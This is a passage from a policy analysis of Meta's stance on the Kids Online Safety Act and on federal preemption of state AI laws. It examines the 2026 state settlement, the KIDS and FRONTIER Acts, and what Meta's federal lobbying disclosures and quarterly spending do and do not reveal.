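Critics disagreed about what Meta hoped to gain. Fight for the Future thought Meta's real goal was AI preemption. It also argued that KOSA suits large platforms because it hurts their smaller competitors and leaves their business model intact. Mitchell's sources pointed to the App Store Accountability Act as well as preemption. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that Meta's change led them to suspect the bill itself would get worse. Josh Golin of the child-safety group Fairplay concluded that Meta could accept a duty of care "if they get their pound of flesh in return".

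These explanations are compatible, since a single package could have given Meta all of these things. The timing supports the idea of a trade, because Meta had opposed KOSA for years and changed its position eight days after Axios reported that the bill might come with preemption and app-store age checks. But the timing doesn't show which part mattered most. AI preemption alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the subject-matter version would have left most state AI laws standing and the language Reuters saw concerned children's safety, privacy and lawsuits.

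A less cynical explanation is also possible. KOSA had 75 Senate sponsors and the support of both Senate leaders, so Meta may have concluded that the bill would eventually pass and that it was better to influence the text. Meta also had a commercial reason to prefer a federal law, which would bind TikTok and YouTube too.

### Two bills with the same name

In the last full week of June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a compromise called the KIDS Act, which contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, just over the two-thirds that its fast-track procedure required. The bill's other measures include limits on disappearing messages for minors and a requirement that AI chatbots disclose that they are not human (Politico, *Kids’ safety package wins House approval*, 2026).

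The KIDS Act does not preempt state AI laws, and it lets states adopt stronger protections for children than its own. Meta's stated aim of uniform national standards would require barring states from doing so, because otherwise California could write stricter rules than Texas and Meta would have to follow both. The House bill would therefore have spared Meta a federal duty of care but given it no relief from state laws.

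KOSA's Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, rejected the KIDS Act the same day, calling it a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Blackburn had already claimed White House support for KOSA's duty of care, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). During the summer, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of KOSA that included the duty of care. The two chambers did not reconcile their bills, and by late August a Meta official was saying of KOSA, "We didn't get there this Congress."

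### The settlement with the states

The official was explaining a settlement of 26 August, in which Meta agreed to pay states to end their claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026) gives the maximum as $17.1 billion, while Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion over ten years. By Meta's figures, about $5.3 billion of the $18 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments, so Meta may pay only about $12.7 billion.

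Once a court approves the deal, Meta must by default limit teenagers to two hours a day across both apps and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that is not personalized. Several of these terms cover the same design features as KOSA, and the Meta official told reporters that the deal was meant to reach "basically the same place". The official added that legislation would have been better because it would have bound Meta's competitors at once. The conditional payment suggests that Meta was sincere, since it gives the states a financial reason to press YouTube and TikTok to accept the same limits.

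The settlement also weakens the theory that Meta would accept such rules only in return for preemption. Meta accepted them without preemption, in exchange for an end to the states' claims, which suggests that lawsuits were a large part of its concern all along. The families suing Meta were not parties to the settlement.

KOSA's supporters still saw a need for a law after the settlement, Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reported that day. About two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. They were not asking Congress to replace state laws, and in May, 45 attorneys general had warned that an earlier version of the KIDS Act could limit their power to enforce stronger state protections.

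### Federal preemption after the November election

Democrats won the House in November and will hold the majority from January 2027. No federal law preempts state AI laws generally, and the Blackburn package has not become law. The main preemption bill still pending is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and three colleagues introduced in July to carry forward part of their June draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it does not pass by early January.

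The FRONTIER Act would preempt less than the June draft. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it preserves laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws and state rules on the use of AI. The bill would therefore leave in place the state child-safety laws that Meta wants Congress to replace. It would also add federal duties, the heaviest for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Meta would very probably be among them if it trained a model large enough to qualify.

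On 19 November Trahan proposed to go further and make the bill a floor, which would preempt only state laws that protect people less than the federal rules do. That would seem to leave little of the industry's case for preemption, because companies would still face different rules in the strictest states. Republicans may resist the change, and President Trump could veto the result. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to push Democrats toward lighter regulation than many of them want.

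Meanwhile, the administration has continued to pursue preemption without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its law in May with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. No court had ruled, so the lawsuits may have pressured Colorado into weakening its law, which an executive order could not do by itself, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

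Meta has made no known public statement on federal preemption since the election. When it announced the August settlement, it said it would continue to advocate for legislation requiring app stores to verify users' ages.

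## What Meta's lobbying disclosures show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report it every quarter. In its report for April to June 2025, Meta disclosed lobbying on the budget bill that contained the moratorium but did not mention the moratorium itself. The clearest reference to preemption came in April 2026 from McGinley LLC, a lobbying firm that Meta pays. The firm disclosed that it had discussed "state AI law preemption issues" on Meta's behalf and listed the White House and the Senate among the bodies it had contacted.

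### What a quarterly report must contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company with its own lobbyists to list the "specific issues" they worked on, with bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the text that PolicyRisk reprints. The company must also name the lobbyists and the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. It reports its lobbying spending for the quarter as a single estimate, to the nearest $10,000.

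Meta doesn't have to divide its reported lobbying spending among issues or say which side it took. Its report for the second quarter of 2025 lists the App Store Accountability Act, which Meta supports, right before the Kids Online Safety Act, which it opposed at the time, without indicating its position on either.

Under the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company's reported lobbying spending includes research and planning for use in contacts with officials, as well as payments to outside lobbying firms, although those firms name their lobbyists only in their own reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect* (2010), a company must also count the part of its trade-association dues that pays for lobbying. Meta's totals should therefore include some of the money that funds its trade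 groups' lobbying.

The Act's definition of lobbying excludes work aimed at state governments and "grass-roots" lobbying, such as advertisements that urge voters to call their senators. A company can instead report its spending under the tax code's definitions, which include both, so two companies' totals may cover different things. The Act also exempts replies to a Federal Register notice inviting public comment. Meta's March 2025 request to the White House for preemption was such a reply, so it did not count as a lobbying contact.

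### Meta's report for the second quarter of 2025

Greg Maurer signed Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter on 21 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. That was the legal deadline, according to *Lobbying Disclosure Act ("LDA") Reports Due This Month* (Baran and Graham, 2025), so the disclosure came too late to inform the debate. The report names 13 lobbyists, including Maurer and Brian Rice, the two executives who ran Meta's California super PAC.

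The report has a page for each of ten subject areas. The page for the computer industry lists "H.R. 1, The One Big Beautiful Bill Act" and, separately, "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence". The words "moratorium" and "preemption" do not appear in the report.

The H.R. 1 entry is ambiguous because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, and Meta also had major interests in those parts. The bill let companies immediately deduct the cost of domestic research and new equipment, which is valuable to a company building data centers. The House version also threatened higher taxes on investors from countries that impose digital services taxes, which fall largely on American technology companies. Meta could have lobbied on either provision without discussing state AI laws.

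Meta's report lists H.R. 1 on its computer-industry page rather than its tax page, which makes it less likely that the company was lobbying on the bill's tax clauses. The tax page covers digital services taxes and corporate tax, and it lists contact with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative, but not with Congress. The computer-industry page does list the House and Senate, and the moratorium on state AI laws was the part of H.R. 1 that most directly concerned the computer industry. Meta therefore probably lobbied on the moratorium, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the company uses the same page for a wide range of subjects, including human trafficking and a federal rule on payment apps.

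The number of lobbyists is a poor measure of how much effort Meta put into lobbying on AI, because the same 13 people appear on seven of the ten pages, including one about visas for high-tech workers. In addition to the House and Senate, the computer-industry page lists 11 executive-branch bodies, from the White House to the Department of Education, but doesn't link any of them to a particular bill.

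The phrase about "continued conversations" is weaker evidence than the H.R. 1 entry because Meta reuses it in its report for the first quarter of 2026, which the financial data site Quiver Quantitative (2026) reposted. By then Meta was listing many more AI bills, including the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules, and the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The 2026 report doesn't mention preemption or a moratorium either.

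Press summaries of two other reports are similar. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* says that Meta lobbied on AI regulation in the last quarter of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) mentions AI transparency for the second quarter of 2026. Neither article mentions preemption, but each summarizes Meta's long list of issues in one sentence and may have left it out.

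A report can also cover preemption without using the word, since a company may just list a bill that contains a preemption clause. For example, Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists the KIDS Act. An early version of that bill worried state attorneys general because of its preemption clause.

### More specific reports by others

Other organizations gave more detail in their disclosures. In the same quarter that Meta listed H.R. 1, the reconciliation bill, Anthropic disclosed lobbying on the bill's AI provisions, according to Axios.

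Two opponents of the moratorium were even more explicit. A *Lobbying Report* (2025) signed on 21 October lists "H.R. 1, Reconciliation law provision relating to a moratorium on AI regulation". The report almost certainly came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, because it includes the group's San Francisco address and the name of its lobbyist, India McKinney. Another *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 17 October, names staff of the progressive group Demand Progress. It records "opposition to potential federal preemption of state and local authority over artificial intelligence policy", although the law doesn't require filers to state a position. It also lists H.R. 1's effect on state AI laws under several other headings, including the budget and consumer safety.

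Both opponents' reports probably cover the third quarter, which began on the day of the Senate vote, so their entries on H.R. 1 may be left over from the spring.

Meta could have been as specific as the advocacy groups, but its vagueness is not good evidence that it was hiding its work on the moratorium. It lists nearly every bill only by number and title, including bills it openly supports. Advocacy groups also have a reason to publicize their opposition, since their donors and members want to see it. Still, the law requires disclosure of "specific issues", and it is debatable whether the title of a bill hundreds of pages long identifies one.

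### McGinley LLC and Meta's other outside firms

Meta hired the firm of William McGinley, who was White House cabinet secretary in Trump's first term and later the top lawyer for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. McGinley LLC's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Meta took effect on 4 June 2025, the day before Cruz published the broadband version of the moratorium. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the registration covers only technology issues in trade negotiations. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026) reports that Meta paid the firm $120,000 for trade work in the second half of 2025.

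For the first quarter of 2026, McGinley LLC (2026) reported income of $90,000 from Meta and added to its lobbying issues energy for data centers, KOSA, and "uniform AI federal policy and state AI law preemption issues". McGinley contacted the Senate, the Executive Office of the President and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about AI and KOSA. Trump's December order had told OSTP's director and one other adviser to draft a preemption bill. Meta was therefore paying for lobbying on preemption while the White House was developing its proposal.

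McGinley LLC (2026) reported another $90,000 for the second quarter and named preemption again. This time the AI entry began "No specific legislation", left out KOSA and listed only the Executive Office of the President as a contact. McGinley may have discussed the Blackburn package, which White House staff were negotiating that quarter and which had no bill number or published text. But the entry fits a general conversation about AI policy equally well, and it doesn't include Meta's position. Given Meta's public position, McGinley was very probably arguing for preemption.

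McGinley's reports also help explain why Meta's own reports can omit preemption. The Act requires a company to list the issues its own employees lobbied on. If Meta left preemption to McGinley, it could properly leave the subject out of its report and still include McGinley's fee in its spending total.

The lobbying database Legis1 counted 12 in-house lobbyists and more than 40 outside firms working for Meta in the third quarter of 2025. An Issue One analysis reported by Axios found roughly one Meta lobbyist for every six members of Congress, or about 90 in all. Most of Meta's lobbyists therefore do not appear in its own reports.

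The reports of four other firms from the first half of 2026 don't mention preemption:

- Mindset Advocacy (2026) received $50,000 for the second quarter and reported "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", the same phrase that Meta uses.
- Sternhell Group (2026) received $60,000 for the second quarter and reported monitoring proposals on privacy, competition, advertising and similar subjects.
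- S-3 Group (2026) received $60,000 for the first quarter and listed privacy, data security and youth safety.
- Venable (2026) received $40,000 for the second quarter and described its work only as "issues related to social networking".

Mindset's report also shows that such descriptions can be out of date. It lists data-localization rules in "India, Turkey, Bangladesh", as Meta's report had a year earlier, though Meta had since shortened its own entry to India. Someone had apparently copied the old text. The H.R. 1 entry in Meta's 2025 report can't be old text of this kind, because the bill wasn't introduced in the House until May 2025.

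### Spending by quarter

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta was still the top spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Meta's spending | Events in the preemption debate | Source for the amount |
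|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $8.0 million | Meta asks the White House for preemption | Axios |
| Q2 2025 | $5.96 million | The moratorium passes the House and reaches the Senate | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q3 2025 | $5.84 million | The Senate removes the moratorium on the quarter's first day | Legis1 |
| Q4 2025 | $6.5 million | The defense-bill attempt fails; Trump signs the executive order | Axios |
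| Q1 2026 | $7.08 million | The White House asks Congress for a national standard | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q2 2026 | $5.99 million | Blackburn and the White House negotiate | Axios |
| Q3 2026 | $5.9 million | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Gold |

Quiver Quantitative (2025) put Meta's lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2025 at $5.77 million in July, but a second Quiver Quantitative page (2025), from October, gave $5.96 million for the same list of issues. Meta almost certainly amended its report. Congress.wiki's *Meta Platforms, Inc. and Various Subsidiaries* lists a filing marked "2A", apparently a second-quarter amendment. The annual total also supports the higher figure, which would leave $7.99 million for the first quarter, in line with the $8 million that Axios reported. The lower figure would leave $8.18 million.

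Each of these sums covers everything Meta lobbied on in Washington, so none is the cost of its campaign for preemption alone. In the first quarter of 2025, the issues included encryption, digital services taxes, political advertising and immigration, according to Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025).

Meta's total lobbying spending also did not rise and fall with the debate over preemption. It dropped by a quarter between the first three months of 2025, when no moratorium was before Congress, and the next three, when the House passed one. It fell again in the second quarter of 2026, as the White House negotiated with Blackburn. Meta may have shifted more of its effort to preemption in those quarters, but the totals would not show that shift.

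*As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying* (Minkin, 2025), from the political reform group Issue One, reported that eight technology companies spent a record $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, as Congress weighed a ban on state AI laws. Meta accounted for more than a third of that. The total includes all of the companies' federal lobbying, not just their lobbying on the moratorium.

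Dividing the total by issue doesn't reliably show spending on AI either. Congress.wiki splits each report's spending evenly among the issues listed. Meta's report for the second quarter of 2025 lists ten subject areas, so that method would assign $596,000 to undersea cables and the same amount to a page that covers AI, child safety, privacy and a dozen bills.

McGinley's fees are the closest available measure of Meta's spending on preemption lobbying. They came to $180,000 in the first half of 2026, about 1.4 percent of Meta's lobbying total for those months, but they also covered work on trade and energy. Meta may have spent far more on preemption through its own staff, other firms and trade-association dues. The lobbying total excludes Meta's super PAC money, which its committees report under election law.

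### Lobbying in the states

Meta's federal reports also don't describe its work on state bills such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California separately requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter, and New York requires lobbyists to report every two months. Meta says on its political engagement page that it regularly discloses its state lobbying, but the reports it links there are all federal. If Meta uses the tax code's definitions, its federal totals include what it spends on lobbying state legislatures but don't list it separately.
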